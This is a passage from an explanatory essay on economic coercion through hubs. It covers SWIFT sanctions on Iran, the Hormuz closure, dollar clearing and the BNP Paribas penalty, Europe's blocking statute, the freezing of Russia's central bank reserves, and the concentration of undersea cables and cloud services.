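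The financial sanctions also disrupted trade that governments had meant to allow. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* reports that food and medicine ran short, even though the sanctions exempted them, because American and European exporters struggled to find a bank that would handle the payments. More of Iran's trade passed through intermediaries in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which made Iran's finances harder to follow. By using the chokepoint effect, Western governments therefore lost some of the panopticon effect.

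### An agreement in 2015 and none after 2018

Economic harm did not immediately produce a concession. Katzman (2013) wrote in *Iran Sanctions* that the sanctions' main goal, a verifiably peaceful nuclear program, "has not been achieved to date", although important Iranian leaders were considering a compromise. A later summary published by USIP suggested that the strategic effects might be fading as Iran adjusted.

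Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013 and a full agreement with the United States, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, Germany and the EU in July 2015. It agreed to inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment in return for promised relief from sanctions. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, who had made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority, said that month that the deal would be "made or broken" by whether the United States wanted to lift the sanctions. SWIFT reconnected some Iranian banks in February 2016.

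Iran made its concession as part of a bargain. The sanctions gave the other governments something valuable to offer, but those governments did not get everything they had asked for. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, but the agreement allowed Iran to continue on a small scale.

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks again or face sanctions itself. The EU had stayed in the agreement, so European law did not require SWIFT to disconnect them. SWIFT complied in November, and Euromoney's *Banking* reports that it called the step "regrettable". SWIFT's compliance fits poorly with Farrell and Newman's expectation that such an exclusion required European agreement. The United States had no jurisdiction over SWIFT's headquarters, but it could make SWIFT comply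 by threatening its business in America.

Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels outside American control. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up one such channel, INSTEX, for trade with Iran. If a German firm sold medicine worth €1 million to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian firm bought pistachios worth €1 million from an Iranian farm, the Italian firm could pay the German one and the hospital could pay the farm, so no money would have to cross Iran's border. This method works only to the extent that trade is balanced. INSTEX did little to improve Iran's outside option. Its first transaction, for medical equipment, did not take place until March 2020, and Cipriani and colleagues describe the system as largely unused.

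Iran's oil exports fell steeply again after 2018, but the government made no concession comparable to the one in the 2015 nuclear agreement. From 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits one after another. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, against an agreed maximum of 3.67 percent.

Unlike in 2012, the Europeans now opposed the American policy. Their opposition did not keep Iran's banks on SWIFT, but it gave Iran a reason to wait to see whether Europe would provide relief. The American demands had also grown. In May 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve, including an end to all enrichment, a withdrawal from Syria and an end to support for armed groups such as Hezbollah. To meet them, Iran would have had to abandon much of its foreign policy as well as its nuclear program.

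Iran also had less reason than in 2015 to believe that sanctions relief would last. Its banks had been back on SWIFT for less than three years when they lost access again, even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Any later president could repeat what Trump had done, so a promise to lift sanctions was worth less to Iran, however much the sanctions hurt.

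These conditions all changed in 2018, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Events in 2025 give a little more evidence. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a clause linked to the 2015 agreement to bring back UN sanctions, which returned in late September over the objections of Russia and China. The EU also restored many of its own sanctions. The United States and Europe were on the same side again, yet Iran did not make a new deal on the scale of 2015 before war began five months later. Allied agreement was evidently not enough by itself, though five months is a short test, since the interim deal of 2013 came twenty months after the first SWIFT disconnection. Israel and the United States had also further reduced trust by bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

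### Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea exit from the Persian Gulf. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) reports that recorded transits fell by 96 percent between February and March, to fewer than three ships a day. Iran had threatened for years to close the strait, but the threat had not prevented the attack.

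Iran lies on the Strait of Hormuz and could make the passage too dangerous to use, without needing the kind of legal authority that Belgium has over SWIFT. Other exporters had few ways around the strait. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines to ports outside it, but during the closure these carried only about 2 million barrels a day more than before, an eighth of the crude oil that ships had previously carried through the strait.

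Veetil and Vemmarath modelled a sustained closure of Hormuz that lets through a tenth of the usual trade. They estimate that it would cut world output by about 2.8 percent, and that the pipelines would reduce this loss by at most half. South Korea would lose about 10 percent of its output, because its refineries and power plants run mostly on oil and gas from the Gulf. The model leaves out strategic reserves and the fact that people use less when prices rise, so an actual closure should reduce output by less. The estimates are more useful for showing which countries would lose most. Relative to the size of their economies, countries that mainly sell through Hormuz lose four to five times as much as those that mainly buy through it.

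Iran ships most of its oil from ports inside the Gulf, so it must let some tankers through to protect its own sales. Closing a strait is far less precise than disconnecting a bank. In 2012 SWIFT removed about 30 Iranian banks and left some 10,000 other institutions connected, whereas the closure of Hormuz hurt Asian importers and Iran's Arab neighbours as well as its enemies. Similar harm to neutral countries made Britain retreat in 1914, but after years of sanctions Iran had much less trade and goodwill to protect.

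## Dollar clearing and the obedience of foreign banks

Like SWIFT, European banks and companies gave in to US pressure over Iran in 2018. They dropped their Iranian customers, although their own governments wanted them to keep doing business with Iran. They depended on *dollar clearing*, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, mostly through accounts held in the United States.

### How a foreign payment comes under American law

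In the earlier example, an Italian coffee roaster paid a Kenyan exporter $50,000. Their banks, in Milan and Nairobi, weren't American, but the money moved between correspondent banks in New York. If both banks had used the same correspondent, it would only have had to change two entries in its own books. Because they used different ones, the Milan bank's correspondent had to pay the Nairobi bank's, and it could choose between two systems to do so.

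*Fedwire* belongs to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, where both correspondents have accounts. It moves the $50,000 from one account to the other at once, and the Federal Reserve (2025) describes such transfers as final and irrevocable. *CHIPS*, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, is a private system that lets banks settle with less cash by offsetting their payments against each other. If the first correspondent owes the second $80 million over a day and the second owes the first $75 million, Fedwire would move $155 million, while CHIPS could settle the same payments with $5 million.

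CHIPS has only 42 participants. It carried an average of $2.01 trillion per business day in 2025 and $2.21 trillion in the first months of 2026, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). Fedwire settles more than $4.7 trillion a day, as Federal Reserve Financial Services reported in July 2025, though much of that is domestic business.

The economic historian Catherine Schenk explains in *The Dollar's Dominance* (2026) that the New York banks set up CHIPS in 1970 because correspondents could not keep up with the dollar payments coming from London. British banks had considered their own dollar clearing system in 1969 but gave up the idea because they expected the big New York banks to get most of the benefits anyway. Few banks try to become global correspondents today because a worldwide network of accounts is expensive to build and carries legal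 risks.

American law applies once the payment reaches New York, even if the coffee never enters the United States. The Cleveland Fed's *Cross-Border Payments for Heartland Banks* (2026) explains that each bank in the chain must comply with local law before it passes the payment on. A New York correspondent therefore has to stop a payment that breaks American sanctions. The foreign bank that sent it also risks penalties, because American law punishes anyone who causes another person to violate sanctions.

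Dollars can change hands without passing through New York. A London bank, for example, can settle a payment in its own books if the buyer and the seller both have dollar accounts there. But few trading partners share a bank, and the London bank needs a correspondent to pay dollars to anyone who banks elsewhere.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

*Primary sanctions* apply to people and companies under American jurisdiction. Global Investigations Review's *Guide to Sanctions* (2024) lists American citizens, permanent residents and companies organized under American law, including the foreign branches of American banks. *Secondary sanctions* penalize third parties abroad for dealing with a sanctioned target, even when there is no American connection. The usual threat is exclusion from the American economy. Ruys and Ryngaert write in *Secondary Sanctions* (2020) that foreign firms have to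 choose between trading with the target and keeping access to the American market.

The US government treats its sanctions on foreign payments that merely pass through New York as primary because an American bank takes part. Critics call them secondary because they regulate trade between two foreign countries. The legal scholar William Dodge argues in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Part II* that such sanctions violate international law when dollar clearing is the only connection to the United States.

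Abely and Anderson (2026) examined 127 enforcement actions that the Treasury's sanctions office made public between January 2017 and January 2025. About a fifth relied on dollar clearing, alone or with other connections to the United States, but these accounted for 60 percent of more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements. In one case, a tobacco company in Mumbai agreed to pay $332,500 over a shipment from India to North Korea whose only American connection was that the customer had paid in dollars. The practice may be changing, since none of the 15 actions between President Trump's return to office and mid-May 2026 relied on dollar clearing alone.

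Correspondent accounts also give American investigators access to information. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld subpoenas for three Chinese banks' records on a North Korean front company. One of the banks had no U.S. branch, but the court relied on its alleged use of a U.S. correspondent account, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *DC Circuit Court requires subpoenaed Chinese banks to produce documents*.

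### What BNP Paribas had to lose

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate American sanctions. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes how the bank hid these customers. A BNP compliance officer warned in 2005 that nine Arab banks had accounts at BNP only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. When some Cuban payments were held up in the United States in 2006, BNP deleted the Cuban names from the messages and sent the money again as a lump sum.

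BNP agreed to pay $8.97 billion, which included a $140 million fine but was nearly all forfeiture of the money it had moved. The plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014), set the fine at twice the bank's gain, so BNP had made only about $70 million from the business. The total penalty was about 128 times that gain. A bank considering the same business would expect to profit only if it thought the chance of such a penalty was below 1 in 128, or 0.8 percent.

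New York's banking regulator also suspended part of BNP's dollar clearing for a year from January 2015, mainly in oil, gas and commodity finance. BNP could work around this because Bank of America Merrill Lynch agreed to clear dollars for its Swiss commodity finance business, according to *BAML to clear US dollars for BNP commodity finance unit*. The regulator could have imposed a much harsher penalty, but it left the bank's New York licence in place, the NZ Herald reported. BNP's shares rose 3.6 percent the next morning, which Fortune's *BNP shares rise as bank escapes worst case outcome* (2014) attributed to relief that the bank had avoided a complete ban. The approximate size of the payment had already leaked, so the rise suggests how much investors had feared that BNP would lose access to dollars.

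The French government could not protect BNP. Christian Noyer, the governor of France's central bank, said in May 2014 that the payments had not broken French or European rules. President François Hollande raised the case with President Barack Obama, who declined to intervene. The plea agreement required BNP to strengthen its compliance with American sanctions. For five years, the bank also had to give American prosecutors the name of anyone who asked it to conceal their identity in an apparent attempt to evade those sanctions.

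BNP needed dollars but still broke the rules for eight years. Its payments got through because correspondents in New York could check only the names in the messages. To make it obey, Washington also needed investigators, prosecutors and a penalty far larger than the profit from the violations. This fits Farrell and Newman's condition that a state must have institutions able to use a hub. BNP's branch in New York made the prosecution easier, since the United States had ordinary territorial authority over it. After such cases, other banks became more cautious, and some withdrew from sanctioned countries even where the law still allowed business.

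### European governments against European companies

When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, the European Union tried to keep its companies in Iran. In August it updated its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The statute also bars European courts from enforcing penalties under those sanctions and lets companies sue for damages. A company can apply for an exemption if staying in Iran would seriously harm its interests.

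The statute was a weak counterweight. The maximum fine for breaking it in Germany was €500,000, a tiny fraction of BNP's penalty. Violations were also hard to prove, because a company could leave Iran and give commercial reasons or none.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice somewhat tightened the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled the contracts for the telephone and internet service that the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli needed. The court ruled that if the evidence suggested a company was following American sanctions, the company had to prove it had another reason for cancelling. But it also told the German courts to consider whether keeping the customer would expose the company to disproportionate losses. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, so Telekom could defend the cancellation by pointing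 to how much it stood to lose there.

Total left Iran, as did the carmakers Peugeot and Renault and the shipping company Maersk. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Even the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member governments, refused to lend in Iran after the EU authorized it to. The bank borrowed heavily from international investors and feared losing access to American markets.

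INSTEX, the European payment channel for trade with Iran, completed only one transaction, in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in March 2023 and accused Iran of blocking further transactions for political reasons. Iran had complained for years that a channel for food and medicine was of little use unless Europe also bought Iranian oil.

Iran had a point, because the method needed balanced trade and, without oil, Europeans bought very little from Iran. INSTEX also did not protect companies from secondary sanctions. A manufacturer could avoid American banks when it sold to Iran, but it still needed them for the rest of its business. Ruys and Ryngaert say it is uncertain how well blocking statutes and special payment channels work, and in this case neither kept many companies in Iran.

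### How far the influence over allies went

The United States had changed how European companies behaved, against the declared policy of their governments and without governing any European territory. That comes close to informal dominance. As in nineteenth-century Argentina, local interests sustained it. The banks' own compliance departments did much of the enforcement, so American officials rarely had to step in.

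The influence also lasted, and Washington could not easily reverse it. After the nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016, the United States lifted many of its secondary sanctions, but large European banks stayed away from Iran. Secretary of State John Kerry met bankers in London that May and encouraged them to do legitimate business in Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former US Treasury official, publicly refused. Remaining American sanctions still barred Iran from clearing dollars, and the banks could not be sure that a later administration would honour Kerry's assurances.

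The United States had less influence over European governments than over European companies. When it tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, 13 of the 15 Security Council members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, rejected its right to do so. The Europeans restored the sanctions themselves only in 2025, for their own reasons. Washington also had less influence over companies that could do without dollars. Small Chinese refineries with little international business kept buying Iranian oil, which made it easier for Iran to refuse American demands.

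American influence was therefore strong over internationally active companies but much weaker over their governments' foreign policy. It was also narrower than Britain's influence in Argentina, where the whole economy had developed around British trade. European companies had to give up Iran, which was a small market for most of them, so their obedience does not show that they would give up a market as large as China on the same terms.

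### Whether sanctions are driving countries away from the dollar

Farrell and Newman expected coercion through hubs to drive others towards alternatives, and Farrell told the economist Paul Krugman in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026) that this is now happening. Edward Fishman writes in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before. If sanctions were seriously damaging the dollar, its share of international business should be falling.

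The dollar makes up about 57 percent of the reserves that central banks hold in foreign currencies, and the euro about 20 percent. The dollar's share is well below its peak of more than 70 percent around 2000, but only slightly below its 1995 level of just under 60 percent. Much of the fall from the peak came before 2010, and so before the harshest financial sanctions on Iran and Russia.

The dollar's share of currency trading has hardly fallen. Traders exchanged an average of $9.5 trillion a day in 2025, and the dollar was on one side of 90 percent of the trades. Many pairs of smaller currencies have no active market, so a trader sells one currency for dollars and uses the dollars to buy the other.

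Schenk reports that the dollar's share of SWIFT messages rose from about 40 percent in the four years before 2022 to 58 percent in January 2026, when the euro had about 14 percent and the Chinese renminbi 3 percent. The January figures exclude payments within the EU and any payment that no longer uses SWIFT. If a Russian importer pays a Chinese supplier in renminbi through another system, that payment drops out of the count and the dollar's share goes up slightly. The figures are good evidence that most of the world still pays in dollars, but they can't measure how many sanctioned businesses have stopped doing so.

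The political scientist Daniel McDowell argues in *Bucking the Buck* (2023) that sanctions make the dollar politically risky to use, so individual governments that face them look for ways to need it less. For example, after the United States imposed sanctions on several Russian billionaires and their companies in April 2018, Russia's central bank moved about $100 billion of its reserves out of dollars within months. Turkey also cut its holdings of American government bonds and bought gold while its relations with Washington worsened. A central bank can make such changes by itself, but changing the currency used in trade is much harder because foreign suppliers and their banks have to accept the new one.

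Such moves away from the dollar do not necessarily lead to a general flight from it. In 1951 the United States froze the dollar assets and payments of entities linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Britain did not restrict China's use of sterling, so China used it more in trade, but the dollar still later replaced sterling as the world's leading currency.

### Rival payment systems

China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 to settle payments in renminbi. US sanctions on Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, had encouraged Chinese leaders to build such systems. CIPS now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. But most of them are Chinese banks and their foreign subsidiaries, and CIPS still relies on SWIFT for messages. As much as 75 percent of cross-border renminbi payments start in Hong Kong.

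These limits matter less if CIPS is meant as insurance. Fishman thinks China wants a system it could expand quickly if it lost access to the dollar, and does not need to replace dollar clearing worldwide. If that is the aim, a small market share in peacetime is a poor measure of success. Success would depend on whether China's main trading partners would accept renminbi in a crisis, which has not been tested.

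European projects have mostly dealt with payments inside Europe. The payment service Wero, which a group of European banks introduced in 2024, had more than 40 million users by late 2025 and competes with American card companies and PayPal. In October 2025 the European Central Bank decided to continue preparing a digital euro, an electronic form of cash for the public. It planned a pilot for 2027 and thought it could start issuing the currency in 2029 if lawmakers approved the project in time. Christine Lagarde, the bank's president, has called the digital euro "a political statement concerning the sovereignty of Europe". These projects could make it harder for Washington to disrupt payments between Europeans, but they would not have helped BNP or Total, which needed dollars for business outside Europe.

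Schenk doubts that any rival can soon match the dollar, because none has markets as deep. In a deep market, a central bank can sell billions of dollars of bonds in a day without driving down the price. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so a foreign holder of renminbi cannot be sure of getting money out quickly. The euro has no common fiscal policy behind it, and gold pays no interest. Even Tether, the most widely used *stablecoin* (a digital token meant to keep a fixed value), is backed by dollar assets, so its growth adds to the demand for dollars. Sterling's decline also took decades, and the leading central banks cooperated to manage it, whereas since 2008 they have cooperated to preserve their access to dollars.

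This is a good argument against a sudden collapse of the dollar, but American leverage can shrink without one. If a sanctioned country with 1 percent of world trade stopped using dollars, the dollar's share of world payments would barely change, yet Washington would lose most of its financial hold over that country. Governments that expect sanctions have the strongest reason to stop using dollars. European banks have less reason to do so and more business to lose, so dollar clearing may keep its power over allies longer than over the adversaries it is usually meant to coerce.

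## The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022

Russia had spent years preparing for American financial sanctions when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its central bank had cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about a tenth but still held about a third of them in euros. Within four days the European Union, the United States and their allies froze about $300 billion of the reserves, nearly half the total. A brief financial crisis followed, but Russia continued the war. In late 2026, with the war in its fifth year, European governments were still arguing over what to do with the money.

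### How governments froze the reserves without seizing them

A central bank keeps foreign reserves so that it can pay for imports or support its own currency in a crisis. Russia stored its gold at home, but most of its other reserves were bonds and deposits, which exist as entries in the books of foreign institutions. To support the ruble with German government bonds, for example, Russia's central bank would have to sell the bonds, receive the euros in a European account and then buy rubles. European institutions would have to change their records at each step. If their governments forbid them to do so, Russia still owns the bonds but can't use them. Seizing the bonds would take ownership away from Russia, and international law generally protects a state's property from that.

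According to *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions about Russian assets* (Euronews, 2026), about €210 billion of the money was in the EU, including €185 billion at Euroclear in Brussels. Euroclear is a depository, a company that holds securities for banks and governments and records who owns them. It holds more than €45 trillion. The Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* puts the Russian assets in France at about €18 billion. Only about $5 billion was in the United States, so the most important hub this time was under European jurisdiction.

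When one of the frozen bonds matures, the borrower repays Euroclear, which can't pass the money on to Russia, so the cash builds up at Euroclear's own bank. At the end of June 2026, Russian assets made up €202 billion of that bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The €202 billion includes money that belongs to other sanctioned Russians. Euroclear invests the cash, and Interfax (2026) reports that the income rose from €821 million in 2022 to €6.9 billion in 2024, then fell to €5 billion in 2025 as interest rates came down. Since 2024 the EU has collected most of this income for Ukraine.

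### From the freeze to the ruble's recovery

The allies announced on Saturday, 26 February, that they would freeze the reserves and remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The freeze took effect on Monday. The ruble, which had traded at about 80 to the dollar before the invasion, fell past 100, and Russians queued at cash machines.

Russia's central bank would normally have supported the ruble by buying it with foreign currency. Instead it raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent, which gave savers a reason to keep their money in rubles. The government also ordered exporters to exchange 80 percent of their foreign currency earnings for rubles, which partly replaced the purchases the central bank would have made. Other rules restricted transfers abroad, stopped foreigners from selling Russian shares and limited withdrawals from foreign currency accounts to $10,000.

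On 2 March the EU named seven banks for removal from SWIFT, which disconnected them ten days later. The list included VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. It left out Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, because European customers used them to pay for Russian oil and gas. Sberbank stayed connected until June.

The ruble fell to its low of about 120 to the dollar in the second week of March. By the end of April it was stronger than before the invasion, and in June the central bank brought its interest rate back down to 9.5 percent. The exchange rate made the economy look healthier than it was. Many people who wanted to sell rubles were not allowed to, and imports had collapsed, so Russian companies needed fewer dollars. Russia's car factories, which relied on foreign parts, made about two-thirds fewer cars in 2022 than in 2021.

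### Why the forecasts were wrong

In March 2022 President Joe Biden said Russia's economy was on track to be cut in half in the coming years. In April the International Monetary Fund expected it to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, and the World Bank expected 11.2 percent. According to later official estimates, it shrank by between 1 and 2 percent in 2022 and grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years.

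The forecasters were too pessimistic mainly because Russia kept selling energy. The war raised energy prices, and the EU did not ban seaborne imports of Russian crude oil until December 2022. Russia's current account surplus, roughly what it earned abroad minus what it spent there, reached about $230 billion that year, more than three-quarters of the frozen sum. Because its income surged just as the allies froze its reserves, Russia had little need to draw on them.

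Military spending also lifted growth. A tank adds to measured output as a car does, but it doesn't improve anyone's standard of living. By October 2024 the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21 percent to curb inflation, higher than in the emergency of 2022, and in 2025 growth slowed to about 1 percent. Some of the damage that forecasters expected in the first year may have come later and more gradually, but it is hard to separate the later effects of sanctions from those of the war itself.

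### Deterrence, concessions and a weaker war effort

Fishman distinguishes between sanctions meant to deter an action, those meant to reverse a policy and those meant to weaken an adversary. The Biden administration tried deterrence first, warning Russia of "swift and severe consequences" if it invaded. Russia invaded anyway. But the allies had never publicly threatened to freeze its reserves, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting sanctions had imagined they would. The warning's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether an explicit threat would have worked.

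The allies also had a good reason not to make that threat, since Russia could have responded by exchanging its euros for gold or Chinese yuan before the invasion. A freeze works best as a surprise, which makes it hard to use as a deterrent, because the other side has to know about a deterrent for it to work. China and other governments with large reserves now know that a freeze is possible, which may make them more cautious but also lets them prepare.

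The freeze did not change Russian policy either. In September 2022 Russia declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, and it continued the war. The allies had offered it little reason to stop. They said the assets would stay frozen until Russia paid for the damage, and the World Bank estimated in February 2025 that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion. On those terms Russia would not get its $300 billion back even if it withdrew. Iran, by contrast, could expect substantial sanctions relief when it accepted nuclear limits in 2015. The assets may still play a part in a settlement. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have put $100 billion of them into rebuilding Ukraine.

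There is better evidence that the freeze weakened Russia's war effort, though only moderately. Russia pays its soldiers and most of its arms factories in rubles, which it can raise through taxes and borrowing at home. It needs foreign currency for imports such as electronics and machine tools, but its export earnings covered these. The freeze took away reserves that Russia could have used if those earnings fell, so the government had to be more careful with what remained.

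The frozen money also helped Ukraine. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to use the income from the assets to repay the loans. By November 2025 Ukraine had received nearly $35 billion, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw.

### How Russia adapted

Russia had begun adapting after the West imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, when it set up its own network for card payments and a domestic alternative to SWIFT. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, Russians could still use their cards at home. The central bank had also bought gold and yuan, which the allies could not freeze. Its switch from dollars to euros turned out to be a mistake, because it had prepared for American sanctions that Europe would not join.

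After the invasion, Russia found new customers for its oil. India had bought very little of it before the war, but by 2023 Russia supplied more than a third of India's crude imports. China also bought more, and the yuan's share of Russia's export earnings rose from less than 1 percent to about a third by the end of 2023. This reduced Russia's exposure to Western banks but made it more dependent on Chinese ones. A Russian company with yuan can easily buy Chinese machinery, but it may struggle to find a seller elsewhere who wants yuan.

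Goods that Western companies could no longer sell to Russia often still reached it through third countries. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew about tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than that small economy could plausibly have used. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also became important intermediaries. Each additional trader took a margin, so Russia paid more for the same goods.

Energy remained Russia's main protection, partly because its opponents did not want to go without Russian supplies. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian oil to lower prices. Fishman points out that Moscow received a windfall and made no concessions on Ukraine in return.

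### American pressure on banks in third countries

For almost two years, foreign banks took little risk by handling Russian payments outside the dollar system. In December 2023 Biden signed an order threatening to cut off their American correspondent accounts if they served Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the United States widened the threat to cover most dealings with Russian banks and companies it had already sanctioned over the war.

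Banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates began to delay or reject payments from Russia, including payments for ordinary consumer goods. For a large Chinese bank, as for BNP Paribas before it, access to dollars was worth much more than the business that put it at risk. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and China's exports to Russia in March were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier.

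The pressure on foreign banks made Russia's imports slower and more expensive, but trade partly recovered as Russian importers turned to small regional banks with no American business and to agents who passed payments through other countries. China's exports to Russia ended 2024 at about $115 billion, slightly more than in 2023. Importers reported that agents typically charged several percent of each payment. If every importer of Chinese goods had paid 5 percent, fees would have totaled about $6 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Russia's annual output. This estimate may be too high, since many importers did not need agents, but it also leaves out losses from waiting weeks for a payment to arrive.

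### The dispute over using the assets

In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed using the assets to finance Ukraine. Under the plan, Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. The Commission argued that the plan was not confiscation, because Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear.

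EU leaders rejected the idea in December 2025. Instead, 24 member states agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. That month the EU made the freeze indefinite. Until then, the freeze had needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing.

The €90 billion soon looked too small. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the Commission to look again at the Russian assets, but Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, told his parliament in October that he was certain the Commission would not (The Brussels Times, 2026, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*). On 27 November EU leaders failed to agree on a further loan of €45 billion and postponed the decision to December (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).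 The Russian assets remained frozen and unspent.

Belgium opposed the plan because Euroclear could have ended up owing money it no longer had. If the sanctions ended unexpectedly, Russia could demand its cash while Ukraine still had it. Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of capital, and a loss of less than 5 percent on its Russian assets would wipe that out. The European Central Bank refused to promise emergency cash. Belgium therefore wanted the other member states to share the risk and demanded guarantees without a time limit, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. De Wever also feared that Russia would confiscate European companies' property in Russia, and mentioned a possible attempt to assassinate Euroclear's chief executive, according to Daily Sabah.

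Russia has retaliated in court. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block the ruling, as The Moscow Times reported in *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). EU law does not recognize such judgments, but Russia can try to enforce them against assets in Russia or in friendly countries. The Russian central bank is also using European courts. In September it challenged the EU regulation that bars its claim, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In November it asked a Belgian court to seize documents at Euroclear's headquarters.

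Euroclear warned that using the assets could also drive foreign investors out of the eurozone. So far the freeze alone has not done so. The value of the securities held at Euroclear has kept growing, and in July 2026 the rating agency Fitch called the legal and liquidity risks from the Russian assets remote over the next 12 to 18 months. Still, the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the freeze, at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen. Fishman explains that users thought those currencies were just as open to political use as the dollar, so they had no reason to switch. Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their earlier average. A foreign depository cannot freeze gold that a country keeps in its own vault.

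Investors might react more strongly if the EU spent the money. Supporters of moving the assets to a new EU-owned custodian cite a precedent from March 2003, when the United States transferred $1.7 billion of Iraqi state assets to an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But that was less than 1 percent of what Russia has in the EU, and the United States had just invaded Iraq.

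## Internet traffic, cloud services and satellite links

Governments could freeze Russia's money because a few institutions kept the records. The internet's designers tried to avoid that kind of dependence by building a network in which no single computer was essential. Internet traffic still came to rely on a limited number of cables, buildings and companies, many of them American. For years the United States used this position to monitor foreigners and seldom cut them off, but it now denies services more readily. In Ukraine, a private company and its founder have made some of the decisions about denying service themselves.

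### How a distributed network came to have hubs

When someone in Nairobi emails a photograph to a friend in Lisbon, software divides it into small packets, and each computer along the way passes them to another one closer to Lisbon. If a link fails, the computers can send the packets by another route, provided that route has room for the traffic. Rerouting doesn't help if the company that runs the friend's mailbox closes the account. Despite these limits, rerouting persuaded many people in the 1990s, including President Bill Clinton, that governments could not control the internet.

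Almost every internet route between continents is a submarine cable, as in the days of the telegraph. Farrell and Newman cite a 2013 estimate that about 300 cables carried 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. There are more cables now, and a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that they carry over 99 percent of this traffic, because a unit of capacity costs 2,800 times as much by satellite. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables near Egypt, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections.

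Four companies make most undersea cables, according to The Republic of Agora (2025): SubCom in the United States, NEC in Japan, Alcatel Submarine Networks in France and HMN Tech in China. Asia Times puts the first three firms' combined 2021 market share at 87 percent. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which used to rent space on telephone companies' cables, increasingly build their own.

On land, much internet traffic passes through *internet exchange points*, buildings where networks connect to one another. Linking 100 networks directly to one another would take 4,950 lines, while linking each of them to an exchange takes only 100. This saving creates a hub, much as preferential attachment does among banks.

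The market for cloud services, which rent out computing and storage, is even more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. These companies group their data centers in *regions*, and one of the largest clusters is in northern Virginia.

Farrell and Newman repeat an estimate that 70 percent of global web traffic passes through Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia, but the 2016 magazine headline they cite makes the claim about all of Loudoun County, where many other companies also have data centers. Even for the county, the figure is implausible. About a fifth of internet users live in China, and most of their traffic stays in the country. If they use the internet as much as other people do, nearly 90 percent of everyone else's traffic would have to cross one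 American county. Much of that traffic is video, and companies store copies of popular videos close to viewers. Data center capacity is a better measure of the area's importance. Northern Virginia has more of it than any other place, with 13 percent of the world's total according to a 2024 study by Virginia's legislative auditors.

### PRISM and upstream collection

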